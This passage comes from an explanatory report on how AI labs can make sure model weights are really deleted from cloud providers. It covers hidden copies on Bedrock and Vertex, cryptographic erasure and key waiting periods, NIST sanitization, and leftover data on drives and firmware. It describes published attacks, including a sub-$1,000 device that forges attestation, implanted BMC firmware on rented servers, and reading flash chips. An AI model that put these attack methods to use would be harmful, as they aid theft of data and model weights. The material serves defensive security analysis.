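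Bedrock customers can also copy some models to other Regions, the geographic areas into which AWS divides its cloud, and share models with other accounts. A recipient has to copy a shared model to a Region before using it, according to AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026). It is safest to assume that each copy must be deleted separately, and that the original owner can't delete a copy in someone else's account.

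Fine-tuned versions of a lab's private model could expose more valuable weights than imported models do. A thief who recovered an imported version of Llama would gain only the customer's changes, because the original is free to download. AWS doesn't say whether it stores each fine-tuned model as a full set of weights or as a small file of changes. If it stores full sets, every customer's fine-tuned model is another near-complete copy of the lab's model.

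### Vertex AI and Foundry

As of 2025, Google's Vertex AI also made a copy that was easy to miss. When a customer uploaded its own model, Vertex AI copied the files to a bucket that Google managed, and the copy stayed there even if the customer deleted the original from its own bucket. To remove the copy, the customer had to take the model off any endpoint (the address where a running model receives requests) and then delete the model from Vertex AI. Google's general deletion limit of about six months probably applies to any data left after that, since Vertex AI is part of Google Cloud.

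Microsoft's Foundry also offers fine-tuning, including for OpenAI's models. As of 2025, customers could delete a fine-tuned OpenAI model at any time. If a deployed model went unused for 15 days, Microsoft automatically removed the deployment but kept the model, so the model could seem to have been retired while its weights were still in storage. Microsoft published its 2017 figures for Azure storage years before it offered this service, so they are only a rough guide to what happens after a customer deletes a model.

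### A lab's own model in a provider's catalogue

A lab such as Anthropic that offers its model through Bedrock has less control over that copy than any Bedrock customer has over a fine-tuned model. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS has one "Model Deployment Account" for each model supplier in each Region where Bedrock is available. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the suppliers have no access to them.

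After a lab delivers a model, Bedrock puts a "deep copy" of the lab's software for running and training it into these accounts. AWS mentions only software, but the software is useless without the weights, so they must be in the same accounts or somewhere else Bedrock can reach. If AWS put the example model in ten Regions, it would hold at least 20 terabytes of weights in ten accounts the lab couldn't access.

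AWS presents this separation as a privacy protection. Businesses that use Claude on Bedrock may not want Anthropic to see what they type, and Anthropic can't read Bedrock's logs if it has no access to the accounts. Without that access, Anthropic also can't delete its own weights there or check that someone else has deleted them.

So when a lab retires a model, AWS has to delete these copies. AWS hasn't explained in its public description of the accounts what triggers the deletion, how long it takes or whether the lab receives confirmation. Removing a model from the catalogue would stop customers from using it, but wouldn't by itself erase the copies. AWS might also keep the weights for a while, for instance if some customers had paid in advance to use the model. The lab's private agreement with AWS may settle these questions.

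Without such an agreement, it isn't clear that the standard deletion terms would help. AWS defines customer content as material that a customer transfers to it "in connection with a customer's account," along with results computed from that material. A checkpoint that a lab trains on AWS and saves in its own S3 bucket easily fits this definition, but weights in an account that belongs to the Bedrock team may not. AWS's promise to delete content after a customer closes its account would also be hard to apply, since those weights aren't in an account that the lab can close.

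By contrast, when Microsoft began offering Claude through Foundry in late 2025, Anthropic ran the model itself, and Azure handled access and billing. Microsoft therefore doesn't need its own working copy of the weights, and Anthropic is responsible for deleting them when it retires the model. But Anthropic also rents computers from Microsoft, so some copies could be on Azure hardware.

### Published timings compared

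The table compares what the three largest cloud companies have published. Times are counted from the customer's deletion command, or from the end of the account or subscription. A blank cell means that the company documents discussed above contain no figure or no mention of a notice. Google's two months and Azure's two days are typical times, and neither company presents its figure as a deadline.

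| What the customer deletes or ends | Recovery period | Active systems | Backups | Notice of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: file in Cloud Storage | 7 days by default; customer can choose up to 90, or none | About two months, typically | 180 days | |
| Google: project | 30 days | About two months, typically | 180 days | |
| AWS: file in S3 | None, unless the bucket keeps old versions | | | Only for deletions by lifecycle rules, and not for internal copies |
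| AWS: EBS volume | None, unless a Recycle Bin rule applies | | | |
| AWS: imported or fine-tuned model on Bedrock | | | | Success code for the command only |
| AWS: account | 90 days | | | |
| Azure: blob | None, unless soft delete is on | Rarely more than two days (2017) | | |
| Azure: storage account | Two weeks (2017) | | | |
| Azure: subscription | 90 days | 180 days | 180 days | |

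## Deleting weights by destroying their encryption keys

Google and Microsoft allow themselves up to about 180 days to clear deleted data from their backups, and AWS publishes no deadline. If a lab encrypted its weights with a key it can destroy, it can avoid much of this wait by destroying the key, a method called cryptographic erasure.

### How 32 bytes can protect 2 terabytes

Cloud providers use envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and a second key encrypts the first. Google Cloud (2024) explains how its storage systems do this.

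When the lab uploads its 2-terabyte file, Google splits it into chunks of up to several gigabytes. At 2 gigabytes per chunk, the file becomes 1,000 chunks. The storage system creates a new random data key for each chunk and encrypts the chunk with it. It then sends the data key to Keystore, Google's internal key service. Keystore encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves Keystore, and returns the result, called a wrapped key. The storage system keeps the wrapped key near the chunk.

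To read the file, the storage system sends each chunk's wrapped key to Keystore. Keystore checks that the system is allowed to use the master key, then unwraps the data key and returns it for the system to decrypt the chunk. This arrangement is practical because Keystore handles only 32-byte keys, not the gigabytes of data they protect. The wrapped keys can be stored on ordinary drives because they are useless without the master key.

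If Google holds three replicas and three monthly snapshots of the example file, 12 terabytes in 6,000 chunks, spread over many drives, all depend on one 32-byte master key. Destroying every copy of that key makes all 12 terabytes unreadable at once, including any on drives that are switched off or in storage. An attacker making a billion billion guesses a second would then need more than 10^51 years on average to find the key. Google says that ciphers of this type also resist quantum computers, which matters if someone steals an encrypted backup and keeps it for decades.

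All this assumes that the master key protects only the weights, but by default it protects much more. Google has one or more master keys for each service, not for each customer, so it can't destroy one to delete a single lab's file. It also backs up these keys and describes them as "indefinitely recoverable."

When Google uses cryptographic erasure on an ordinary Cloud Storage file, it must therefore destroy a key further down the chain. If it destroyed only the wrapped data keys on its live systems, a backup that included copies of them would still be readable. Most of Google's storage systems have keys between the data keys and Keystore's master key. Destroying one of those could solve the problem, but Google doesn't say which keys it destroys.

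### Who can decrypt, and who can confirm that the key is gone

If the lab uses the default keys, which the provider manages, the provider's systems can decrypt the weights for as long as those keys exist. At Google, the lab can't view a default key's details or a log of its use, so it can't confirm that the key is gone. AWS customers can't delete the keys that AWS owns or manages for them.

With a customer-managed key, the lab can disable or destroy the master key, but until it does, the provider's systems still decrypt the file for anyone the lab has authorized. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* (2026), no Google employee has access to customers' unencrypted keys. AWS says the keys in its service are unencrypted only while in use, inside tamper-resistant hardware security modules. These protections would make it hard for an insider to steal a key, but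 they would do less against an insider who could get the storage service to make a valid request, because that person wouldn't need to see the key.

When the lab destroys a customer-managed key, it gets some evidence of the destruction. Google still shows destroyed keys in the customer's list of keys, according to Google Cloud's *Delete Cloud KMS resources*, and AWS records the deletion in the customer's activity log. But the provider writes these records, and they can't prove that the provider has no other copy of the key.

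A lab can also generate a key itself and import a copy into the provider's service. Importing doesn't stop the provider from using the key, and it creates another copy to destroy. Google lets customers restore a destroyed key by importing it again, so the weights may still be recoverable as long as the lab's original exists. On AWS, however, once a customer deletes an ordinary imported key, importing the same key material again won't decrypt the old data, because AWS ties each encrypted item to one particular entry in its key service.

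Alternatively, the lab can keep the master key outside the provider's cloud, in its own key manager or another company's. The provider then has to ask the key manager to unwrap a data key each time it needs one. If the lab runs the key manager, it can refuse the request, or destroy the master key and inspect the hardware that held it. If another company runs it, the lab has to rely on that company's word. Either way, the lab can get better evidence that the master key is gone. But the provider's systems receive unwrapped data keys and readable weights whenever they use the file, so the lab can't prove that nobody there kept a copy.

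The provider learns least if the lab encrypts the file before uploading it and never shares the key. The provider then stores 2 terabytes of data that it has never been able to read, and only the lab has to account for copies of the key. Google also offers tools for encrypting files before upload with keys held in Google's key service, but then Google has the master key.

This works well for an archived model. But to run the model in the cloud, the lab has to decrypt the weights on the provider's hardware. A lab could reasonably encrypt its archive itself and use customer-managed keys for the copies in service.

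### Waiting periods for destroying a key

If an engineer destroys the wrong key, the lab could permanently lose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. To guard against this, the three largest providers normally wait before destroying a customer-managed key. During the wait, nobody can use the key to decrypt anything, but someone with the right permissions can restore it.

Google waits 30 days by default before destroying a key, and the customer can choose any wait from 24 hours to 120 days, according to Google Cloud's *Key version states*. Keys that can only be imported have no minimum. The customer must set the wait when creating the key and can't change it afterwards, so a lab that may want to delete its weights quickly has to choose a short wait before training starts.

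After the wait, Google removes the key from its active systems, and within 45 days it removes the key from all backups. Google takes an hourly snapshot of the database that holds customers' keys and keeps it for four days. It also copies a full backup to disk and to archival storage every day. Google says it can use a destroyed key that remains in a backup only to recover a whole region after a disaster, not to restore individual keys.

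Google has changed both parts of this schedule. In late 2021, it cut the time allowed to purge a destroyed key from 180 days to 45, according to *Built-in transparency, automation, and interoperability for Cloud KMS* (Galiette and Shah, 2021). Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS release notes* show that it then raised the default wait from 24 hours to 30 days for keys created from February 2024. The default total therefore fell from 181 days to 46, then rose to 75 for the newer keys.

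A customer that asks AWS to delete a key can choose a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. The default is 30. AWS may delete the key up to 24 hours after that period ends. A key that the customer has replicated in several Regions takes longer to delete, because the primary key's waiting period starts only after AWS has deleted the last replica. The two periods total at least 14 days, or 60 with the defaults.

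AWS calls the deletion irreversible but doesn't say how long its own backups of a key last. According to *Durability protection*, a page in AWS's documentation for its China regions, the company stores redundant encrypted copies of customers' keys. It also keeps offline hardware security modules in safes in several locations, in case a region loses all its online modules. Opening a safe requires staff from two independent teams. AWS excludes imported keys from these protections, which is a disadvantage for most customers but could suit a lab that wants few copies of its key.

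Azure's wait is 7 to 90 days, and the default is 90. Customers can skip the rest of the wait by purging a deleted key, which takes a separate command and a special permission. But Azure Storage and most other services that use customer-managed keys require purge protection, a setting that blocks early purging. A lab that keeps its weights in Azure Storage therefore has to wait at least 7 days, and it has to choose the length of the wait when it creates the key vault, the container that holds the key. Microsoft's description of the process doesn't mention internal backups of purged keys.

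The table applies these rules to a lab that, on 1 January 2027, requests the destruction of a single-region key. The backup column uses the same start date.

| Provider | Wait allowed | Earliest end of wait | Default end of wait | Key gone from backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 24 hours to 120 days | 2 January | 31 January | 16 February at the earliest setting, 17 March by default |
| AWS | 7 to 30 days | 8 January | 31 January | No date given |
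| Azure, with purge protection | 7 to 90 days | 8 January | 1 April | No date given |

At Google, the default settings make the weights unrecoverable by 17 March, 105 days before the 30 June limit for ordinary deletion. The shortest wait for a key generated at Google increases that lead to 134 days. Even with the longest wait, which ends on 1 May, the key is gone from Google's backups by mid-June, slightly before the limit. At AWS and Azure, the lab knows when it can no longer restore the key, but it can't calculate when the provider can no longer restore it.

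The risk falls in steps during this time. Until the wait ends, a thief with a stolen administrator's account may be able to restore the key. After that, until Google's key backups expire, a thief would need to recover the key from a backup of the key database, get past the further layers of encryption that protect it, and find a surviving copy of the weights.

The lab should therefore delete the file on the same day it schedules the key for destruction. If it only destroys the key, the complete encrypted file stays in the bucket, and restoring the key makes the file readable again. Google recommends having different people manage the keys and the data, and supports keeping the two in separate projects. A thief would then have to steal two accounts to undo both deletions.

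### When the US standard accepts key destruction

The current US standard for erasing storage is NIST Special Publication 800-88 Revision 2, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which replaced a 2014 version. NIST, the US agency that sets technical standards, writes its guidance mainly for federal agencies, but many companies use it, so it is a useful test of whether a lab can treat a destroyed key as real deletion.

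According to a summary by BitRaser, a company that sells data-erasure software, Revision 2 accepts cryptographic erasure under several conditions. The encryption must have a strength of at least 128 bits, meaning that an attacker would need about 2^128 attempts to break it. Google's 256-bit encryption exceeds this. The encryption must also cover all the sensitive data on the device. The organization must erase all the related keys, including those that encrypt other keys, and keep a detailed record of what it did.

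The hardest condition for a cloud customer concerns copies of the key. The standard warns that cryptographic erasure may be unsuitable if anyone has backed up the key, deposited it with a third party or stored it outside the device, because someone could use that copy to recover the data. Google and AWS both back up their customers' keys. Google's 45-day limit gives the lab a date after which no backup should remain. AWS's and Microsoft's descriptions of key deletion give no such date, so a lab that wanted to follow the standard with either provider would have to ask for one.

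Providers keep almost all cloud keys on different machines from the data. The standard doesn't seem to rule out such keys, although a strict reading would. In its notice announcing *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, NIST says that the new version clarifies when externally managed keys are "potentially acceptable." NIST's public draft of July 2025 asked for a high level of confidence about how and where such keys had been stored and managed.

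NIST also said in the draft that cryptographic erasure, despite its problems, may be cloud customers' only option because they usually can't reach the physical drives to overwrite or destroy them. It advised organizations to understand how well the method would work before putting sensitive data in such storage. A lab would therefore need to decide how to manage its encryption keys before saving its first checkpoint.

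### How cryptographic erasure can fail

Suppose the lab starts saving checkpoints under Google's default keys and switches to a customer-managed key a month later. The new key protects only files saved after the switch. The lab can rewrite the older checkpoints under the new key, but this leaves the original copies in soft delete, among old versions or in backups, still encrypted with Google's keys. Destroying the lab's key has no effect on those copies, so the lab has to wait for ordinary deletion, which could take the full 180 days.

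The same mistake is worse on a bare-metal server, where the first copy may have been unencrypted. NIST's draft advised against relying on cryptographic erasure if a device had held, or might have held, sensitive data before encryption was turned on.

Even a lab that used its own key from the start may have more keys than it realizes. Many organizations replace their keys regularly, a practice called rotation. When a lab rotates a key in Cloud Storage, Google encrypts new files with the new version but leaves existing files encrypted with the old one. If training lasts 90 days and the lab rotates its key every 30 days, the checkpoints will be encrypted with three different versions. An engineer who destroys only the latest version leaves two-thirds of the checkpoints readable.

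Specialized key storage creates more copies of a key. AWS customers can use a service called CloudHSM to keep keys in their own cluster of hardware security modules. When a customer deletes a key there, AWS doesn't remove it from backups of the cluster, and anyone who creates a new cluster from a backup may recover the key. To destroy the key, the customer has to find and delete every backup made since the key was created.

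A key kept outside the cloud can also still exist after its entry in the provider's system is deleted. At AWS, deleting the entry has no effect on the external key. If Google coordinates the external key, it sends a destruction request to the outside key manager, according to Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions*. If the customer manages the key manually, the customer has to destroy it separately.

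Destroying the master key may not stop a server that is already using the weights from reading its disk, because the server may keep the data key in memory. AWS warns that data encrypted under a deleted key may remain usable until a service next needs the master key. The lab therefore also has to shut down any servers that are using the weights.

The weights sit in the AI chips' memory while the model runs. At 192 gigabytes per chip, the example model needs at least 11 chips, and a popular model runs on many such groups at once. This memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so it matters less in the long run than the restart copies on the servers' local disks. Those copies remain readable after the master key is destroyed, unless that key protects them too.

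Sharing a key between files creates the opposite problem, because destroying the key deletes too much. Suppose the lab encrypts all 90 of its 14-terabyte checkpoints with one key and later wants to delete one. It can't destroy the key without losing the other 89, so it first has to re-encrypt those, 1,246 terabytes in all, under a new key. Over a single 10-gigabit connection, this would take about eleven and a half days. A lab would use many connections at once, but it could avoid the work by giving each model, or each checkpoint, its own key.

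Sometimes nobody knows what a key protects. AWS doesn't record which files a customer has encrypted with a key. Google offers usage tracking, but warns that its checks can't guarantee that nobody still needs the key. It recommends disabling a key first and watching for programs that fail, but a lab could have to wait three months to catch a program that runs once a quarter. Engineers who are unsure whether a key also protects a current model will probably put off destroying it, which leaves the old weights recoverable.

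### Releasing keys only to approved software

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a drive or a network but not in the memory of a running server. Confidential computing can narrow this gap. The processor creates a protected area of memory that the provider's software can't read, and encrypts data before it leaves the chip for the memory modules. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's since the H100 generation, have similar protections.

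Before a lab sends its key to such a machine, it needs to know that the machine is genuine and runs only approved software. The hardware establishes this through attestation. It computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The lab's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs. If both checks pass, the key server sends the decryption key in a form that only the machine's protected area can open. The machine then decrypts the weights inside that area and runs the model.

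This helps with deletion because it can leave the provider with only encrypted copies. If the approved program never writes readable weights to a disk, the copies on local drives, like those in the storage service, can't be read without the lab's key. The lab can stop releasing the key, shut down the machines and destroy the key, and no readable copy should remain. The key server has to be outside the provider's control, or an insider could change the list of approved programs.

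Providers sometimes overstate this protection. Google Cloud wrote in a white paper that data on one of its confidential computing products can remain encrypted "at all times while in use," but the processor has to decrypt the data to compute with it. The product protects the decrypted data by keeping it inside the chip or in memory that other software can't reach.

Anthropic has studied this approach for its own models. In June 2025, it and the security company Pattern Labs published *Confidential Inference Systems*, which covers design principles and security risks for systems that protect both users' data and model weights. The paper isn't evidence that Anthropic protects all its rented machines this way. Doing so would be a large project for a lab that runs its models on several companies' chips, because each kind of chip needs its own protections or a workaround.

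A few months later, *TEE.fail* (2025) showed how someone with physical access could defeat the protection. A team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. With it, they extracted secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation, which proves that a machine is protected. An attacker with such a key can forge that proof, and a lab's key server would then send the decryption key to an ordinary machine that the attacker can read. The researchers showed that forged proofs could also undermine the protections on Nvidia's AI chips.

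Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' defenses. This is a concern for a lab that rents its machines, because some of the provider's staff can open the servers, though the exclusion may be reasonable for a company worried about hackers on the internet. The attacker would still need to install the device unnoticed and gain deep control of the machine's software while the lab was still releasing the key. Once the lab has destroyed every copy of the key, a forged proof is useless unless the attacker already used one to copy the weights.

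## Erasing servers and drives before reuse or disposal

The local drives of rented servers often hold weight copies that the lab's encryption key never protected. Before the provider gives a drive to another customer or disposes of it, it needs to sanitize the drive so that nobody can recover the old data.

### What is on a server's local drives

Training jobs use local drives because they are faster than network storage. CoreWeave recommends its servers' local drives for temporary data such as "intermediate training artifacts," caches and logs. Programs in containers, the usual way of packaging software for these clusters, also write files there by default. Weights can therefore end up on a local drive without an engineer deciding to put them there.

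CoreWeave's servers typically have eight local drives, according to CoreWeave's *What RAID configuration does local storage use*. The drives work as four pairs. The server splits each file across the pairs and writes the same data to both drives in a pair, so that it can keep running if one fails. Each drive would hold about 500 gigabytes of the 2-terabyte example file. A thief would need at least four drives, one from each pair, to get the whole file.

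A training checkpoint is usually split across more drives. If 500 servers each save an equal share of a 14-terabyte checkpoint, each server stores 28 gigabytes, with 7 on each drive. A drive can accumulate parts of many checkpoints, but it would still hold only a small part of each. A thief would therefore gain more from the drives of a server that runs the finished model.

### Clear, purge and destroy

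NIST sorts sanitization methods into three categories, which NIST defined in its 2025 draft by how hard someone might try to recover the data.

To clear a drive, the owner overwrites or resets everything a user can reach through the drive's normal interface. This stops someone who plugs in the drive and looks for old files. To purge it, the owner makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, usually by sending a built-in command that makes the drive either erase all its storage, including areas users can't reach, or destroy its internal encryption key. The drive may still be reusable afterward. To destroy a drive, the owner melts or burns it, for instance, so that the data is just as hard to recover and the drive can't store anything again.

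NIST lets organizations choose a category according to how sensitive their data is. It assumes that governments may have advanced laboratories, so an AI lab worried about foreign intelligence services should want its drives at least purged.

For techniques, the final version of NIST's standard mostly refers readers to other documents. These are IEEE 2883, an engineering standard for erasing storage, specifications from the National Security Agency, or another standard approved by the organization doing the erasing. A lab therefore can't tell from a provider's statement that it follows NIST's guidelines whether the provider clears, purges or destroys its drives.

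### Why overwriting can miss data on a solid-state drive

On a magnetic hard drive, new data normally replaces the old data in the same physical place. AI servers mostly use solid-state drives, which store data in flash memory. These drives can write data in small units called pages, but can erase it only in much larger blocks. When a computer overwrites a file, the drive's controller writes the new data to empty pages and updates its internal map. The old data remains until the controller erases the block containing it.

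The controller also keeps spare memory that the computer can't address. In NIST's example, a drive contains 1,024 gigabytes of memory, but the user can access only 900. Old data could be anywhere in the 1,024, so software that overwrites all 900 can still miss some of it.

*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), by Wei, Grupp and colleagues, measured how much data survives erasure. The researchers wrote recognizable patterns to 12 drives, tried various ways of erasing them, then took the drives apart and read the memory chips directly. The drives had between 6% and 25% more memory than advertised. On one drive, they found up to 16 old copies of the same small file.

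The researchers tried 13 methods of overwriting a single file, including several from government standards, and none was reliable. Depending on the method, the worst trial left roughly 4% to 75% of the file on the drive. Overwriting the drive's free space 100 times didn't help much. Overwriting the whole drive twice usually worked, but one drive still had about 1% of its data after 20 passes.

The drives' built-in erase commands worked better, but some had serious bugs. Eight drives supported such a command, and the researchers could check the results on seven. Four of those erased everything reliably. Two worked only under certain conditions, but correctly reported when the command had failed. The seventh reported success but had erased nothing.

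Reading the chips wasn't difficult, and the researchers' equipment cost only $1,000 to build. They estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200.

These results are 15 years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about the drives in a current AI server. But flash memory still can't be overwritten in place, and NIST still warns that overwriting may miss data on it. An engineer who overwrites a checkpoint before returning a server may therefore leave some of the old data on the drive.

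Built-in erase commands have improved. In 2011, a command to erase every block, including those the user can't reach, existed only in a draft standard, and none of the 12 drives supported it. Such commands are now a normal part of data center maintenance. Google Cloud's *Erase data* explains how to use the built-in secure-erase feature of a server appliance that customers run on their own premises. Nvidia provides a single command that erases the solid-state drive in its InfiniBand network switches and destroys the drive's encryption keys.

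Many drives now encrypt everything they store, so they can erase themselves by destroying an internal key. One of the drives from 2011 did this in less than a second. But Wei and colleagues couldn't confirm that the key was gone, and they thought it too optimistic to assume so because they had found bugs in other drives. They preferred a method that destroys the key and then erases every block, because someone can take the drive apart afterwards and check the blocks. NIST also notes that organizations have to trust the manufacturer to build these commands correctly.

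### When the server goes to another customer

CoreWeave uses encryption to avoid most of these problems. It encrypts the local drives with a key that exists only in the server's memory and disappears when the server restarts. The next customer should find only unreadable data. If the server encrypts the data before sending it to the drives, as this design suggests, old copies in the drives' spare memory are unreadable too.

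This is a good design for a lab that wants its weights erased, because it doesn't depend on a technician remembering to wipe anything. A lab can also restart its servers itself before returning them. But restarting doesn't erase checkpoints in shared network storage, and the key doesn't protect against someone who can control the server while it is running. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI also requires it to clear its servers before reselling them.

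If a server breaks while the lab is still a customer, the provider may give the lab a replacement, repair the original and rent it to someone else. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of companies that rent out AI chips, describes repaired servers waiting in a queue until they join a cluster. If the server stopped working suddenly, the lab may have had no chance to delete anything from it, so the lab depends entirely on the provider's erasure process.

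### Customers who could read other customers' data

Hosting companies have failed to wipe storage between customers. For *Assessing Cloud Node Security* (2011), the security company Context Information Security rented virtual servers from four companies and found other customers' data on servers from two of them. It published the results in April 2011 but didn't name the two, Rackspace and VPS.net, until 2012, according to Computer Weekly's *Investigation reveals serious cloud computing data security flaws*. Amazon and Gigenet passed the test, Silicon UK reported.

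Context's testers found pieces of customer databases and files of scrambled passwords in parts of new virtual disks that should have been empty. They needed only a common tool that searches a disk for readable text. To create a virtual disk, the hosting companies had set aside space on a physical disk and copied an operating system to the beginning of it. They had not erased the rest of the space, so it still held whatever the previous customer had stored there.

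Rackspace wiped the disk space when a customer deleted a server, but its process missed some data. It corrected the process, then spent about a year cleaning or moving thousands of servers that might contain other customers' data. Context tested Rackspace again and found no leftover data. VPS.net said it had installed a fix within 15 days, but gave no details. It used software from OnApp, as did more than 250 other hosting companies. OnApp told Context that wiping every disk by default would put too much load on the hardware, so it made wiping optional.

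DigitalOcean, another hosting company, fixed the same problem twice in one year. It made the first fix in April 2013, after a *Wired* reporter asked about virtual servers that contained a previous user's data. According to DigitalOcean's *Resolved* (2013), new servers would now start with a blank disk, and fewer than 3% of servers had been at risk.

By December, some customers could again see old data on new servers. DigitalOcean explained that wiping had slowed its systems as its business grew, so it had made wiping optional and then turned it off by default. It hadn't sent an email about the change to customers who managed their servers through its programming interface. The company at first denied that any data had leaked, arguing that data a customer hadn't chosen to wipe "should be considered not sensitive." Two days later, it added an update admitting that it had "messed up."

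DigitalOcean then turned wiping back on for every deletion. It also changed its virtual disks so that any part a new customer hadn't written to would read as zeros. This change protects deleted data from other customers even if a wipe fails, but not from an employee who can read the physical disk directly.

The same failure could happen in an AI cluster, and it might expose more on bare metal, where a customer rents a whole server and controls its drives directly. If the provider forgot to wipe an unencrypted drive, the next customer might find complete files. A spy could also have a better chance of finding something valuable than at Rackspace, where the leftover data came from random customers. Relatively few companies rent large numbers of AI servers, and some of them are AI labs.

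A provider that encrypts its drives has much less reason to skip the wipe, because it can destroy the key almost instantly. OnApp and DigitalOcean made wiping optional because overwriting disks took time and slowed their systems. Providers that still overwrite their drives have the same incentive to skip or shorten the process. At 2 gigabytes per second, overwriting an 8-terabyte drive takes about 67 minutes, during which the provider earns nothing from the server's expensive AI chips.

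Reusing drives that still hold data also remains a problem outside the cloud. In a 2026 survey by Blancco, more than 30% of large organizations reported a data leak in the previous year, and a third of those leaks came from reused drives or devices that still held data. This suggests that about one in ten of the organizations had such a leak. Blancco sells data-erasure software, so it benefits from high numbers, and the survey doesn't show how often cloud providers make this mistake.

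### Firmware that stays on the server

Even after a provider wipes every drive, something from the previous customer can remain on the server. Most servers contain a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller or BMC, which lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its operating system remotely. The BMC runs its own software, called firmware, from its own memory chip.

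*The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019), by the security company Eclypsium, tested whether changes to this firmware would survive when a server changed hands. Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server from IBM's SoftLayer service and recorded its serial numbers. It changed one bit in a comment inside the firmware, which was harmless but easy to recognize later. It also created an extra administrator account on the BMC, then returned the server.

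Eclypsium had chosen a data center with few servers of that type, so it got the same server back by renting more of them. IBM had removed the extra account but not the altered firmware or the BMC's old logs, and the BMC's main administrator password hadn't changed.

In a real attack, a spy could rent a server, install malicious firmware, return the server and hope that a lab rented it next. The spy could improve the odds by infecting many servers at a provider popular with labs. According to Eclypsium, a BMC can read its server's files and memory and send data over a network. The spy could therefore copy the weights while the lab was using them. Properly deleting the weights afterwards wouldn't prevent this, and neither would encrypting the drives, because the server has to decrypt the weights to use them.

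Eclypsium first reported the problem to IBM in September 2018. More than five months later, IBM announced in *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019) that it now reinstalled the firmware, erased the logs and created new passwords before giving a server to another customer. IBM rated the problem as low severity, while Eclypsium rated it as critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10.

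Eclypsium said it still had access to a server the next morning, Tech Monitor reported. This doesn't necessarily mean that IBM's fix had failed, because IBM reinstalls the firmware between customers and may not yet have done so on a server that Eclypsium was still renting.

AI servers also have BMCs, network cards and other parts with their own firmware. IBM made the attack easier by giving its bare-metal customers access to the BMC, and a provider can reduce the risk by blocking that access. According to SemiAnalysis, CoreWeave puts a separate Nvidia processor in every server for tasks such as encryption and keeping customers' networks apart. This makes it harder for customers to interfere with each other, but the provider has to check that processor's firmware too.

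BMC firmware still has security flaws. In 2026, IBM's *Security Bulletin* described one in the process for updating the BMC on its Power servers. An attacker who already had administrator access to the BMC could exploit the flaw to run their own code. This kind of flaw could let malicious firmware onto a server, though IBM didn't describe any attack by one cloud customer on another.

Eclypsium advises customers to check a newly rented server's firmware and consider reinstalling it. A lab that rents tens of thousands of servers would have to automate this, and would need the provider's help if it had no access to the BMC.

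### When a drive fails or retires

A broken drive may not respond to an erase command, even though its memory chips still hold all their data. Someone with equipment like that used by Wei and colleagues could remove the chips and read them. The data is protected only if the provider encrypted it beforehand or physically destroys the drive.

CoreWeave's encryption also protects data when one of a server's eight drives fails, because a technician who removes the drive gets only encrypted data. The server may keep running on the other seven with the key still in memory, but the key disappears at the next restart.

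Data centers return some broken drives to the manufacturer for repair or replacement. Microsoft says it erases or destroys a failed drive before returning it. For equipment it retires permanently, it commits to purging or destroying the drives in line with NIST's guidelines, which is more specific than only promising to follow the guidelines.

Google Cloud says it labels storage equipment with barcodes and asset tags, and records each item's location and status from purchase to destruction. It also uses metal detectors, cameras and laser-based intrusion detection to stop people from taking equipment out of the data center without permission, which matters because an employee could easily hide a solid-state drive in a pocket.

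If Google can't erase a retired drive, it locks the drive away until staff can crush or shred it. Its usual method is to overwrite the drive with zeros, but it describes this only for hard drives. If it also overwrites solid-state drives this way, it could miss data in their spare memory, although encryption should make that data unreadable.

Google's May 2024 description also cites older standards, including the 2014 version of NIST's guidelines and a US Defense Department manual associated with overwriting drives several times. NIST's 2025 draft advised against repeated overwriting because it adds very little protection. The draft also recommended shredding or pulverizing only for drives holding the least sensitive data, because modern drives store data so densely that even a small fragment may contain a lot of it.

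Fragments of a shredded drive are probably a minor concern for model weights. A thief who recovered a few gigabytes from them would have less than 1% of the example file and couldn't run the model with it.

AWS (2025) commits by contract to sanitizing storage devices for customers of its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate version of its service for the European Union. Before final disposal, it will degauss, erase, purge, physically destroy or otherwise sanitize any device that held customer data. Degaussing exposes a drive to a strong magnetic field, which erases hard drives but not flash memory. When Wei and colleagues degaussed seven flash chips, all the data survived. AWS also commits to choosing a method designed for the type of device, so degaussing a solid-state drive wouldn't be enough. The commitment covers only final disposal, so it doesn't apply when AWS moves a working drive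 from one customer to another.

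## What standard cloud contracts and European law promise

AWS's promise to sanitize retired drives in its European Sovereign Cloud is also limited to drives that held "Customer Data." The contract's only definition of that term covers just personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. Read literally, the promise doesn't cover a drive that held only model weights. AWS probably sanitizes all its retired drives, since it is unlikely to sort them by what they held. But a lab that wanted to enforce the promise would first have to show that it applied to weights.

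### Whether weights count as customer data

Cloud contracts usually include a main agreement, which covers matters such as payment, termination and liability, and a data processing addendum (DPA), which covers how the provider handles, secures and deletes the customer's data. European privacy law requires terms like those in the DPA for personal data, but each provider decides whether to extend them to other data the customer stores.

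Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* covers all the data a customer provides through Google Cloud under its account, such as a finished model that a lab uploads. It also covers any data the customer derives from that data by using the service, such as a model that the lab trains on Google's chips. This definition applies only if the main agreement doesn't define customer data differently, so a lab with a negotiated contract has to check both documents.

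Microsoft (2025) defines customer data almost as broadly, as "all data" that a customer provides through Microsoft's online services, including software. The definition doesn't mention derived data, so a lab that trained a model on Azure would have to argue that it provided the weights to Microsoft when its training program saved them to Azure storage. That is a natural reading, since the definition doesn't require the data to come from outside Azure.

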